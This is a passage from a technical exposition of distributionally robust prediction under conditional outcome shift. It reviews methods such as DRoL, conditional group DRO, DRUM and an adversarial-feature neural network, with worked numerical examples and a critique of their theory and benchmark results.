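The plug-in matrix always gives a convex quadratic program, but in small samples the corrected matrix may have negative eigenvalues, which one would have to set to zero before solving for the weights.

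### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

To estimate the density ratio, Wang and colleagues merge the covariates of one source with those of the target and train a classifier to predict which population each record came from. By Bayes' rule,

w_l(x) = [Pr(target | x) / Pr(source | x)] · (n_l / N).

Suppose 50 of 100 patients from the source clinic and 130 of 200 patients from the target clinic test positive. Among the positives, the odds of coming from the target clinic are 130 to 50, or 2.6. Multiplying by 100/200 gives the correct density ratio of 1.3.

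With sample splitting, n_l has to be the size of the half used to train the classifier. The preprint's formula for one of the halves uses the size of the whole source sample, which would make the weights about twice as large as they should be.

Logistic regression on the raw covariates assumes that the logarithm of the density ratio is linear in x, and the estimated ratio can be badly wrong when this assumption is false. For example, if the target has the same average age as the source but more very young and very old patients, a logistic regression on age may estimate a ratio of 1 everywhere.

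### How fast the regression estimate converges

Let δ be the largest error of any fitted source model, M the size of the largest source model (both measured over the target inputs), and n the smallest source sample. Suppose the weights are unrestricted and δ is small compared with M. By Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 of Wang and colleagues, the distance from the robust predictor is then, up to constant factors and with high probability, at most

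- δ + M²δ + M³/√N without the correction
- δ + M²δ · (r + η) + M³/√N with the correction.

Here η is the error of the estimated density ratios, and

r = 1/√min(n, N) + δ/M + 1/(δ√n).

The middle term in each bound measures how source-model errors affect the weights. If we know the density ratios and n = 10,000, N > n, δ = 0.1 and M = 5, then r = 0.13, so the correction reduces the middle term by 87%.

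The correction helps most when source models improve slowly with more data. A random-forest result cited by Wang and colleagues implies that halving the error takes about 190 times as much data if three covariates matter. But in a linear regression with few covariates, δ is already about 1/√n, so r is about 1 and the correction does not improve the rate.

The first term, δ, is the same in both bounds, so if M stays fixed as the samples grow, the total error shrinks at the same rate with or without the correction. The correction improves this rate only if M grows, for example because the number of covariates increases. Restricting the weights to H also caps their error at the diameter of H.

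If the density-ratio model is wrong, η does not shrink to zero. The corrected estimate still converges to the robust predictor, because once f̂_l is accurate, its residuals average zero at every x, however we weight them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the corrected estimate is at least as good as the plug-in one. This is true of the order of the error bound, but the corrected estimate can be worse in a particular sample. If wrong density ratios tripled the estimated biases in the example, the weight on the first source would be 0.68, which is further from 0.75 than the plug-in weight of 0.79.

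They also compared the methods in simulations with three sources, 100 to 1,000 examples per source and 20,000 target inputs. The correction reduced the errors in both the weights and the predictor, and logistic density ratios did about as well as the true ones. But the source and target covariates were normally distributed and differed only in their means, so the logistic model was exactly right. The simulations do not test how the methods perform when the density-ratio model is wrong.

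The correction requires an extra data transfer when the sources cannot share records. For the plug-in estimate, each hospital only has to send its trained model to the target site. Estimating density ratios also requires the target site to send its covariates to every hospital.

Theorem 4.3 links the estimation error to performance in the target. If f_Q is the target's true conditional mean, the reward of the estimate f̂ differs from that of the robust predictor f* by at most

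2 · ‖f_Q − f*‖ · ‖f̂ − f*‖ + ‖f̂ − f*‖².

More data reduces ‖f̂ − f*‖ but not ‖f_Q − f*‖. If the target has the first source's conditional mean, the corrected predictor in the table has a reward of 3.84. Unlimited data would raise this to 4, the reward of 2x₁. The best possible reward is 5, but reaching it requires knowing the effect of x₂ in the target, which more samples of the same kind would not reveal.

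### Classification with cross-entropy loss

For categorical outcomes, Guo and colleagues minimise the worst-case *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. They call the method conditional group DRO. With a yes-or-no outcome, their model gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)), and the loss is log(1 + exp(θᵀx)) − y · θᵀx. Averaging over target covariates and source l's outcomes gives

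R_l(θ) = S(θ) + θᵀμ_l,

where S(θ) = E_Q[log(1 + exp(θᵀX))] and μ_l = −E_Q[P_l(1|X) · X]. The minimax problem is therefore

min_θ max_q { S(θ) + Σ_l q_l · θᵀμ_l }.

S depends only on the target inputs, and source l enters the problem only through the vector μ_l. With more than two classes, each source has one such vector for every class except a reference class.

For the two source clinics, let x consist of a constant 1 and the test result, coded 0 or 1. The vectors are then −(0.59, 0.52) and −(0.47, 0.26), where the numbers in parentheses are the prevalence of illness and the share of all patients who are ill and test positive. The solution puts a weight of 1/4 on the first clinic, because that mixture gives a 50% probability of illness after either test result. The robust classifier therefore predicts 50% for everyone. More generally, if the model can represent every mixture exactly, the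 robust classifier reproduces the outcome probabilities of the mixture whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

Guo and colleagues estimate each μ_l with a doubly robust formula:

μ̂_l = −(1/N) Σ_j f̂_l(x_j) · x_j − (1/n_l) Σ_i ŵ_l(x_i) · (y_i − f̂_l(x_i)) · x_i.

Here f̂_l(x) is the fitted probability of outcome 1 in source l. As in DRoL, each source is split so that no model is applied to an example it was trained on.

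Suppose the model for the first clinic gives positives a 70% probability of illness instead of 80%. The first sum then gives a prevalence of 52.5%. The second sum adds 0.5 × 1.3 × 0.1 = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points, which brings it to the correct 59%. If we had also estimated the density ratio as 1.2 instead of 1.3, the result would be 58.5%, because the two errors multiply, as in Lee and Ma's method.

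The theory requires the product of the two errors to be much smaller than 1/√n, which is 0.01 when n = 10,000. If the density-ratio model's error does not shrink as n grows, this condition generally fails unless the outcome model converges unusually fast. The faster convergence rate and the confidence intervals below therefore depend more on an accurate density ratio than DRoL's convergence does.

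### Solving the minimax problem

Taking small steps that lower the objective in θ and raise it in q can fail to reach the solution, because the steps can circle around it or move away from it. For example, suppose we minimise the product uv over u and maximise it over v. The solution is u = v = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.5 increase the squared distance from it by 25% each time.

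Guo and colleagues use the *Mirror Prox* algorithm, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them at the original point. In the uv example, this reduces the squared distance by about 19% per step. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the standard update multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and rescales them all.

More iterations remove the numerical error but not the sampling error. For d covariates, Guo and colleagues first prove that the estimate's distance from the robust classifier is of order (d/n)^(1/4), so halving it may take 16 times as much data. They then improve the rate to √(d/n), so that halving the distance requires only four times as much data, by replacing S with a quadratic approximation. This reduces the problem to a quadratic program like DRoL's. The approximation error is proportional to the square of the first estimate's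 distance from the robust classifier, so it is of order √(d/n).

The theory assumes bounded covariates, N much larger than n, and n much larger than d³, which is 8,000 for 20 covariates. The faster rate also requires the vectors μ_l to be linearly independent. Its bound contains the factor 1 + 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix with columns μ_l. This factor is large when two sources are nearly alike, because σ is then close to zero.

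When sources are similar, a small estimation error can cause a larger error in the predictor. Suppose the source models in a regression are x₁ + 0.07x₂ and x₁ − 0.07x₂, for which the reward-optimal predictor is x₁. If estimation error changes the first model to 1.01x₁ + 0.07x₂, the mixture nearest to zero is the second source alone. The predictor becomes x₁ − 0.07x₂, so an error of 0.01 in one model has changed the predictor's coefficient on x₂ by 0.07. If the sources' coefficients on x₂ were 1 and −1, the same error would change it by only 0.005. If the sources were identical, the predictor would be the same whichever one received the weight, so the hardest case is sources that are similar but not identical.

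### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

Guo and colleagues also construct confidence intervals for the robust classifier's coefficients, for instance to test whether a covariate has any effect in that classifier. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the estimate is approximately normal and centred on the true value. This holds if the weights are fixed in advance, but here they are also estimated from the data, and the assumption fails in two situations.

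In one case, a source takes nearly all the weight, so another source's true weight is close to zero. Suppose that, if we allowed negative weights, the estimate of that small weight would be normally distributed with a mean of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.05. Requiring non-negative weights turns about a third of the estimates into zeros and raises the average estimate from 0.02 to about 0.03. This also distorts the classifier's coefficients. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, it happened when two sources differed strongly in only a few coefficients.

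In the other, the sources are nearly alike, and small errors can move the estimated weight anywhere between 0 and 1. This similarity limits the resulting change in the classifier, but the change can still be as large as the ordinary sampling error, and it is not normally distributed.

Their solution is to try many plausible sets of weights:

1. Draw 500 or 1,000 perturbed versions of the vectors μ̂_l from normal distributions that reflect their sampling error.
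2. Discard draws with extreme values. With two sources, 20 covariates and the largest recommended cut-off probability of 0.01, this means any draw in which some entry is more than about 3.8 standard deviations from its estimate.
3. Calculate the optimal weights for each remaining draw.
4. Hold those weights fixed, refit the classifier to the original μ̂_l and construct an ordinary interval. These are 96% intervals if the final one is to have 95% coverage, because the filter uses up the other 1%.
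5. Take the union of all these intervals.

With enough draws, at least one set of weights is very close to the correct set. The interval for those weights has the required coverage, and the union of the intervals contains that interval. The draws do not require retraining the source models, and 500 draws took about 20 seconds in one simulation.

Theorem 7 guarantees the stated coverage in large samples, and Theorem 8 shows that the union's length still shrinks like 1/√n. But Theorem 7 requires σ² to be much larger than √(log n / n^(1/4)), which is still 0.96 at n = 10,000, so it provides little assurance for nearly identical sources at realistic sample sizes. The theory also overstates how many draws are needed. With two sources and 20 covariates, halving its bound on the perturbation error takes about a trillion times as many draws. In practice, a few hundred are probably enough, because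 with two sources the weights reduce to a single number, and only one draw has to come close to it.

Guo and colleagues ran one series of simulations in which two sources became increasingly different in a few coefficients, and another in which they became increasingly alike. In both series, the coverage of normal and bootstrap intervals fell below 95%, even though the normal intervals used the estimator's actual standard error, calculated from 500 repetitions. The perturbation intervals maintained 95% coverage throughout and were about as long as intervals that corrected for the true bias, which is unknown in practice.

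These intervals cover the coefficients of the robust classifier. A narrow interval does not imply that the covariate has a similar effect in the target.

### A neural-network version with adversarial features

Kim and colleagues designed their method for images and for targets with very few unlabelled examples. It has no convergence theorem like those for the other two methods. The preparation has three steps:

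1. Divide the labelled data into K sources. If there is only one source and no natural grouping, draw random subsamples with replacement. Kim and colleagues use ten, each a fifth of the size of the source.
2. Train one neural network on all the source data and remove its last layer, which leaves a map z(x) from images to features.
3. On these features, fit a separate logistic regression to each source, giving outcome probabilities p̂_k(y|x).

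The main loop trains a final classifier on target inputs. For each input x, it combines the sources' probabilities into a *soft pseudo-label*, Σ_k β_k · p̂_k(y|x), where the β_k are mixture weights. It then makes three updates:

- It moves the features z(x) in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, by at most ε₁.
- It increases the weights of sources whose probabilities give the classifier a higher loss, and keeps the weights within ε₂ of a reference vector.
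- It recomputes the pseudo-label and adjusts the classifier to fit it better at the changed features.

For example, suppose two sources give a patient an 80% and a 40% probability of illness, with equal weights, so the pseudo-label is 60%. If the classifier predicts 70%, its cross-entropy is 0.53 under the first source and 0.87 under the second. With a step size of 1 and no limit on the weights, the second source's weight rises to 0.58 and the pseudo-label falls to 57%, so the classifier's prediction then moves towards 57%.

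The loop never uses real outcomes, so errors in p̂_k pass directly into the pseudo-labels. This is a plug-in method, with no density ratio or bias correction. The theory behind the corrected estimates would be hard to apply anyway, because source and target images may have little overlap.

Kim and colleagues state that the loop minimises an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The loop allows any feature vector within ε₁ of the original, including ones that no real image produces. Allowing these extra vectors can only raise the maximum. But their proof also keeps the original image's pseudo-label when the features change, whereas in their uncertainty class an input that moves should take on the outcome probabilities of its new position.

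The difference can invalidate the bound. Suppose there is one source and the classifier gives everyone a 90% probability of illness. If the source's probability is 90% at the original input and 10% at a nearby one, the true worst-case loss is 2.08, but the surrogate is only 0.33 because it keeps the 90% label. The bound holds if ε₁ = 0 or if the outcome probabilities stay attached to the original input. The second condition is reasonable for small changes to an image that leave its subject the same.

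The method also relies on stochastic gradient steps. In one digit-recognition task, the gradients shrank smoothly at three learning rates over 20 repetitions. This suggests that training is stable, but not that it finds the minimax solution.

### Can random subsamples replace real sources?

Kim and colleagues draw large random subsamples, hoping to capture hidden subpopulations, which the target contains in different proportions. But large random subsamples hardly differ from one another.

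One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The source has 4,739 images, so each subsample has about 948. If a source of this size were split equally between two subpopulations, each subpopulation's share would typically range from 47.5% to 52.5% across ten such subsamples. Suppose the probability of the outcome for some input is 80% in one subpopulation and 40% in the other. The subsamples' true probabilities would then range only from about 59% to 61%, so no weighted average of them would come near the 80% or 40% of a target made up entirely of one subpopulation.

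The justification does not fit this benchmark in any case, because the target is a group that the source lacks rather than a different mixture of the source's groups. The source contains land birds on both backgrounds but water birds only on water, and the target contains only water birds on land.

The method nevertheless did well on Waterbirds, so the subsamples may be useful for another reason. The network outputs 2,048 features, more than there are images in a subsample, so many different logistic regressions can fit the same subsample perfectly. The ten fitted models may therefore differ considerably through sampling error alone. Guarding against mixtures of these models could stop the classifier from relying on features that matter only in some subsamples.

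In a test of transfer from one set of handwritten digits to another, accuracy rose with the number of subsamples up to about seven, then levelled off. We would expect the same pattern from combining several noisy models, so it is not evidence that the subsamples recovered hidden groups.

Real sources with different conditional outcome distributions remain different however much data we collect, but models fitted to random subsamples converge to a single conditional outcome distribution. Collecting more source data therefore removes whatever protection the subsamples gave against conditional outcome shift.

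## Experimental results and the choice of class size

To test a method for unlabelled targets, researchers take a population whose outcomes they know and withhold those outcomes until the method has made its predictions. Simulations are easier to run and let researchers calculate the worst case over the uncertainty class, but only real targets provide evidence on whether the class was sensible.

### Simulated targets

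Wang and colleagues compared DRoL, their regression method for the mixture class, with Group DRO and two models fitted to the pooled source data, one of which used importance weights. They simulated 20,000 target inputs and between three and ten sources, each with its own randomly drawn non-linear function of five covariates. In one version every source had 1,000 examples, and in the other the first source was much larger than the rest. DRoL had the highest worst-case reward for every number of sources in both versions. The pooled models performed very differently in the two versions, since a larger source has more influence on a pooled fit. Importance weighting made little difference, even though it used the target inputs.

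The score was the lowest reward over the mixture class, which is what DRoL maximises. As in the two-source simulation of Guo and colleagues, DRoL was therefore likely to win as long as its estimates were accurate. Wang and colleagues also fitted Group DRO as a neural network and the other methods with XGBoost, so some of the gap between DRoL and Group DRO may come from the type of model.

Li and colleagues compared DRUM, their method for covariates recorded only in the source, with ten other methods. They randomly changed the relation between the missing and the shared covariates 500 times at each of several strengths. DRUM had the lowest worst-case error and also the lowest average error, which it was not built to minimise. However, the distribution of the outcome given all the covariates was the same in every simulated target, as DRUM assumes.

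### Air pollution in Beijing

Wang and colleagues also tested DRoL on real data from 12 monitoring sites in Beijing, predicting the concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) from temperature, pressure, dew point, precipitation and wind. They used five sites as sources and the other seven as targets, fitted separate models for each season from 2013 to 2016, and recorded each method's lowest reward among the seven targets. DRoL's lowest reward was the highest of any method in 15 of the 16 seasons, and Group DRO's was slightly higher in winter 2015.

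This is stronger evidence than the simulation, because nothing guarantees that the relation between weather and pollution at a new site is a mixture of the relations at the five source sites. The two pooled models did worst in most seasons, as we would expect if that relation differs between districts.

All the data came from the same 12 sites in one city, so the 16 seasons are not independent tests. The lowest reward among seven sites also does not show how much higher the rewards were at the other six. A cautious method can raise the minimum while lowering the average, so anyone deciding whether to use DRoL would want to know both.

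### Digit recognition with few target images

Kim and colleagues tested their neural-network method on transfers between three sets of digit images: SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and USPS (digits scanned from envelopes). They gave the method either 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per class. The basic version fits a simple classifier to each random subsample of the source. Another version replaces these classifiers with STAR, an existing adaptation method. The table gives the percentage of target images that each method classified correctly.

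| Transfer | Target images per class | Source-only model | Best existing method | Basic version | Version with STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 100 | 59.6 | 83.3 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 10 | 59.6 | 66.8 | 87.0 | 91.3 |
| MNIST to USPS | 100 | 63.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 95.6 |
| MNIST to USPS | 10 | 63.4 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 91.2 |
| USPS to MNIST | 100 | 60.4 | 96.1 | 90.3 | 97.3 |
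| USPS to MNIST | 10 | 60.4 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 93.0 |

Kim and colleagues' claim that their method is consistently the best holds for the version with STAR, but the basic version did worse than at least one existing method on both USPS-to-MNIST tasks. The gains were largest from SVHN to MNIST with ten images per class, where most existing methods did worse than the source-only model or barely improved on it.

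These tasks are an easy test of protection against conditional outcome shift, because people give a 7 the same label in all three datasets. In the USPS-to-MNIST task with ten target images per class, accuracy changed sharply with ε₁ (the radius for changes to an image's features) but hardly at all with ε₂ (the radius for the mixture weights). The benefit in that task therefore seems to come mainly from allowing for uncertainty about the inputs.

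### Targets with a combination missing from the source

Three other benchmarks have a misleading feature that is closely associated with the label in the source. In Waterbirds, the feature is the background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the feature is gender. In the version of Colored MNIST that Kim and colleagues used, the task is to tell 0s from 1s, and the feature is colour. Each dataset has four combinations of label and feature. The source contains three of them, and the target contains only the fourth, which is water birds on land in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA and green 0s in Colored MNIST.

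| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO on the source groups | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned with target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO trained with target labels | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

The last row serves only as a reference point, since it uses labels that would not be available. The tuned method closed 92% of the gap between the source-only model and this reference on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 9% on Colored MNIST.

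The first two results are impressive but hard to interpret, because each target contains only one class. A classifier that called every bird a water bird would score 100% on the Waterbirds target. The method trains its final classifier only on target images, so part of the gain could come from a general tendency to predict the target's class. Kim and colleagues report accuracy only on the target group. Accuracy on land birds photographed on land would show whether the classifier still distinguishes the two kinds of bird.

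The tuning has a related problem. Kim and colleagues chose from 30 combinations of the two radii using 10 labelled target examples per class. In these benchmarks, those are ten images with the same label, so the procedure favours whichever radii make the classifier predict that label most often. They tuned the competing methods with the same kind of labelled set, which makes the comparison fairer. But someone with no target labels could not expect the results in the third row. Without those labels, accuracy on CelebA fell from 85.0% to 76.0%, still well above that of the other methods that had no target labels for training.

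### Why a larger radius would not rescue Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST, the method labelled more than 92% of the green 0s as 1s, which is far worse than random guessing. The covariate-shift assumption is reasonable here, because a digit's colour doesn't change its label. But overlap fails because the source contains no green 0s from which to learn P(Y|X); all its green digits are 1s. The uncertainty class therefore consists of extrapolations by models fitted to other images.

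If all of these models extrapolate wrongly, so does every mixture of them. Suppose the ten fitted models assign a green 0 a probability between 1% and 10% of being a 0. Any weighted average of these probabilities is also between 1% and 10%, so the class excludes the correct answer for every value of ε₂. Increasing ε₁ does not help, because it moves the image's features but leaves the mixture's label probabilities unchanged. Kim and colleagues do not report the individual models' predictions, but the source-only accuracy of 0.9% suggests that nearly all the extrapolations were wrong.

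On Waterbirds, the source-only model classified almost half of the target images correctly, even though the source had no water birds on land either. Some of the extrapolations must therefore have been good, and the mixtures could come much closer to the truth. The robust method did well where the fitted models already contained useful information about the target, and badly where they contained almost none. No one could have determined from the target inputs alone which case applied.

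A band around the mixtures would include the correct answer for the green 0 only if it let probabilities differ from a mixture by at least 0.9. A class that wide allows almost any labelling. A few labelled green 0s would be much more useful. The 73.1% in the last row of the table shows that the images contain enough information for a much better classifier.

### Cardiac arrest in four countries

Li and colleagues trained DRUM on 9,755 patients from the American cardiac-arrest registry, together with the covariates of patients in Singapore. They predicted which patients in Singapore, Japan and Korea would have a good neurological outcome. Models trained only on the American data predicted too many good outcomes, because good outcomes were much more common among the American patients.

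DRUM reduced the *expected calibration error* by at least 45% at every site compared with the best of the ten other methods. This error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates among patients with similar predictions. The table also gives the *Brier score*, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. The last column gives the Brier score from predicting a zero probability of a good outcome for everyone, which equals the share of patients with a good outcome.

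| Registry | DRUM | Best other method | Predicting zero for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.0320 | 0.0437 | about 0.03 |
| Japan | 0.0315 | 0.0319 | 0.034 |
| Korea | 0.0359 | 0.0363 | 0.042 |

In Singapore, DRUM did about as well as predicting zero for everyone, and all the other methods did worse. DRUM maximises the worst-case improvement over predicting zero, which tends to pull its predictions towards zero. Good outcomes happened to be rarer in the three targets than in the source, so this pull was in the right direction. For a model trained in Singapore and used in America, the same pull would probably make calibration worse.

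DRUM improved calibration but ranked patients less accurately than the source-only model. The probability that a randomly chosen patient with a good outcome received a higher prediction than one with a poor outcome was 0.78 in Singapore, 0.77 in Japan and 0.85 in Korea, compared with 0.84, 0.81 and 0.91 for the source-only model. Without bias correction, DRUM ranked patients about as well as the source-only model, so the loss seems to come from the correction step. DRUM is therefore better suited to telling a family how likely recovery is than to deciding which patients to treat first.

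Li and colleagues chose DRUM's radius and other settings using a small labelled group of patients from Singapore. They used no outcomes from Japan or Korea for training or tuning, so those two registries are the cleaner test. The Brier score improved by only 0.0004 in Japan and Korea, but calibration still improved substantially.

### How the cost of robustness depends on the radius

A class that is too small may exclude the target, and one that is too large can make the predictor guard against targets that will never occur. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, put both effects into one bound. They study a Wasserstein ball of radius r around the source sample. Let d be the Wasserstein distance between the true source and target distributions, and let L be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data move. With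 high probability, the robust decision's target loss exceeds the best possible target loss by at most

L · max(0, d − r) + Λ(r) + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error.

The first term measures how far the target is outside the ball, and is zero once the ball contains the target. Λ(r), the penalty for robustness, is the most that the loss of the best decision for the source can rise within the ball. J_S and J_T are the lowest achievable losses in the source and the target. Like the sampling error, they do not depend on r.

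As r grows, the first term falls at rate L until r reaches d. The penalty rises no faster than L, so the bound cannot increase before r = d, and it cannot decrease afterwards. The radius r = d, the true size of the shift, therefore minimises the bound. As with the earlier balls, the target inputs give only a lower limit on d.

A bound can be loose, and an example from the same paper shows how. Someone chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − a·z|. In the source z is always 1, so a = 1 gives a loss of zero. For any radius below 1, the robust choice is still a = 1. Above 1 it switches to a = 0, which ignores z and has a loss of 1 in every population. The results for two possible targets are:

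| Target | Distance from the source | Loss if r is below 1 | Loss if r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| z = −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

For the first target, the bound rises as r increases from 0.5 to 1, although the decision and its loss stay the same. A radius much larger than the shift doubles the loss for the first target, and a radius that is too small adds half a unit to the loss for the second.

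Li, Mao and colleagues compare DRO with *robust satisficing*, in which the user sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The method minimises the rate at which the loss can exceed that level as the target moves away from the source. Their analysis favours DRO when we know the size of a shift but not its direction, while satisficing can do better when we know the direction but would badly underestimate the size. An example of the second case is a hospital that expects sicker patients next winter but does not know how much sicker they will be.

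### The number of sources also affects the size

The mixture class has no radius by default, but its size depends on how many sources it includes and how much they differ. Suppose the target is a new clinic selected in the same way as L source clinics. The target is outside the class if its probability of illness after a positive test is outside the sources' range. The chance of this is 2/(L + 1), which is 33% with five sources and 18% with ten. Adding sources reduces the chance, but it remains substantial even for a single probability, and a model has many such probabilities.

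Adding sources also makes the predictor more conservative. If L source models are equally strong and their predictions are uncorrelated over the target covariates, the mixture nearest to zero gives each model a weight of 1/L. The guaranteed reward is then 1/L of the reward each model would have in a target that resembled its own source. Real sources usually have something in common, so the reduction is smaller.

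### Prior knowledge and a few target labels

Wang and colleagues simulated a good and a bad restriction on the mixture weights. The target was a mixture of four sources, with a weight of 0.6 on the first and equal weights on the others. In one version, they estimated the weights from 20, 50 or 100 labelled target examples and restricted DRoL to weights within a distance ρ of the estimate.

This version, which combined the labelled target examples with the sources, earned a higher average reward than unrestricted DRoL at all three sample sizes. With 20 or 50 labels, a model trained on the target examples alone did much worse than unrestricted DRoL. With 100 labels, it did better than unrestricted DRoL but still worse than the combined version.

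In the other version, Wang and colleagues centred the class on equal weights, as someone with no real information might do. The true weights are about 0.40 away from equal weights, so the class excluded the target whenever ρ was smaller than that. With a small ρ, this version did worse than using no prior. The harm shrank as ρ grew, because the class approached the full set of mixtures.

Twenty labels helped a lot in this simulation partly because the target really was a mixture of the four sources, which left only three unknown numbers to estimate. The Beijing data provide a harder test. At one site in summer, Wang and colleagues labelled 5% of the target data, about 100 examples. Using the labels to choose the class again improved on unrestricted DRoL, while equal weights improved results in some years and worsened them in others. The model trained only on the labelled examples did worst.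 These results come from a single site, but they suggest that choosing the class is a good use of a small number of target labels.

A method that needs 100 target outcomes to choose its weights is no longer working with an unlabelled target, so we should compare it with other methods given the same 100 outcomes.

### Tuning without target labels

Without target labels, we can leave out each source in turn, treat it as the target and choose the class size that works best on average. Kim and colleagues compared this with tuning on target labels. For the version with STAR, accuracy from SVHN to MNIST with ten images per class fell from 91.3% to 85.1%, and from USPS to MNIST it fell from 93.0% to 87.6%. The other four digit results fell by two points or less. All six were still higher than those of the existing methods, which Kim and colleagues had tuned with target labels. On Colored MNIST,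 though, the advantage over the best existing method was only half a percentage point, well within the variation between runs.

Leaving out a source helps in choosing the class size only if the sources differ from one another in the same kinds of ways that the target differs from them. In these experiments the sources were random subsamples of one dataset, so leaving one out measured sampling variation rather than the effect of moving to a new population. Using hospitals in different cities as sources would make the test more realistic, but with only four or five hospitals, the chosen class size would depend heavily on one or two unusual ones.

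The same point applies to Kim and colleagues' advice to set ε₂ to a large value when there is no prior information. They found that accuracy barely changed over a wide range of this radius, which is unsurprising because their ten models came from subsamples of one dataset. The restriction can matter a great deal when sources disagree strongly, as the two source clinics do.

### Does covariate shift predict conditional outcome shift?

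If large changes in X usually accompanied large changes in Y given X, the target inputs would help us choose the class size. In the 680 replication studies described earlier, the standardised conditional shift was often no larger than the standardised covariate shift. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler therefore used the covariate shift to set the width of their intervals, which were reliable without being excessively wide.

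The proposed explanation for this pattern is a model in which populations differ through many small random changes. These changes affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar degree, relative to how much each normally varies, so the size of the observed shift indicates the size of the unobserved one. The model is plausible when laboratories recruit different volunteers for the same experiment, but less so when populations differ because of one large cause, such as an epidemic or a new treatment.

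In the clinics example, the shift has a single cause. The covariate shift between the clinics is 0.046 in KL divergence, though Jin and colleagues used a different measure. Under label shift, the conditional outcome shift is 0.085, nearly twice as large, so a radius set equal to the covariate shift would exclude the target. If a second disease replaced some of the true positives with false ones, the share of positive tests could stay the same even though fewer of the people testing positive had the first disease. The pattern is therefore a useful default for populations like those in the replication studies, and anyone who relies on it elsewhere is assuming that their target is similar.

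### Reporting where the conclusion changes

Since the data cannot determine the class size, it helps to report how large the class can be before the recommendation changes, as Asiaee and colleagues suggest for treatment effects. Wang and colleagues similarly plot the reward across values of ρ instead of reporting it for only one.

For the two source clinics, let w be the lowest weight that we allow for the first clinic. The worst-case errors of the two best rules are

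- 60% − 40%·w for "ill if positive"
- 53% − 12%·w for "everyone is ill".

"Ill if positive" has a lower worst-case error than "everyone is ill" when w is above 25%, the same error at 25%, and a higher one below that. If our prior weight for the first clinic is 70%, the recommendation changes when the radius ρ reaches 0.64. Few doctors could say whether 0.64 is a reasonable radius, but a doctor may well have an opinion on whether the first clinic's weight could be below 25%, for instance from knowing how many local patients take the medicine that suppresses the test.
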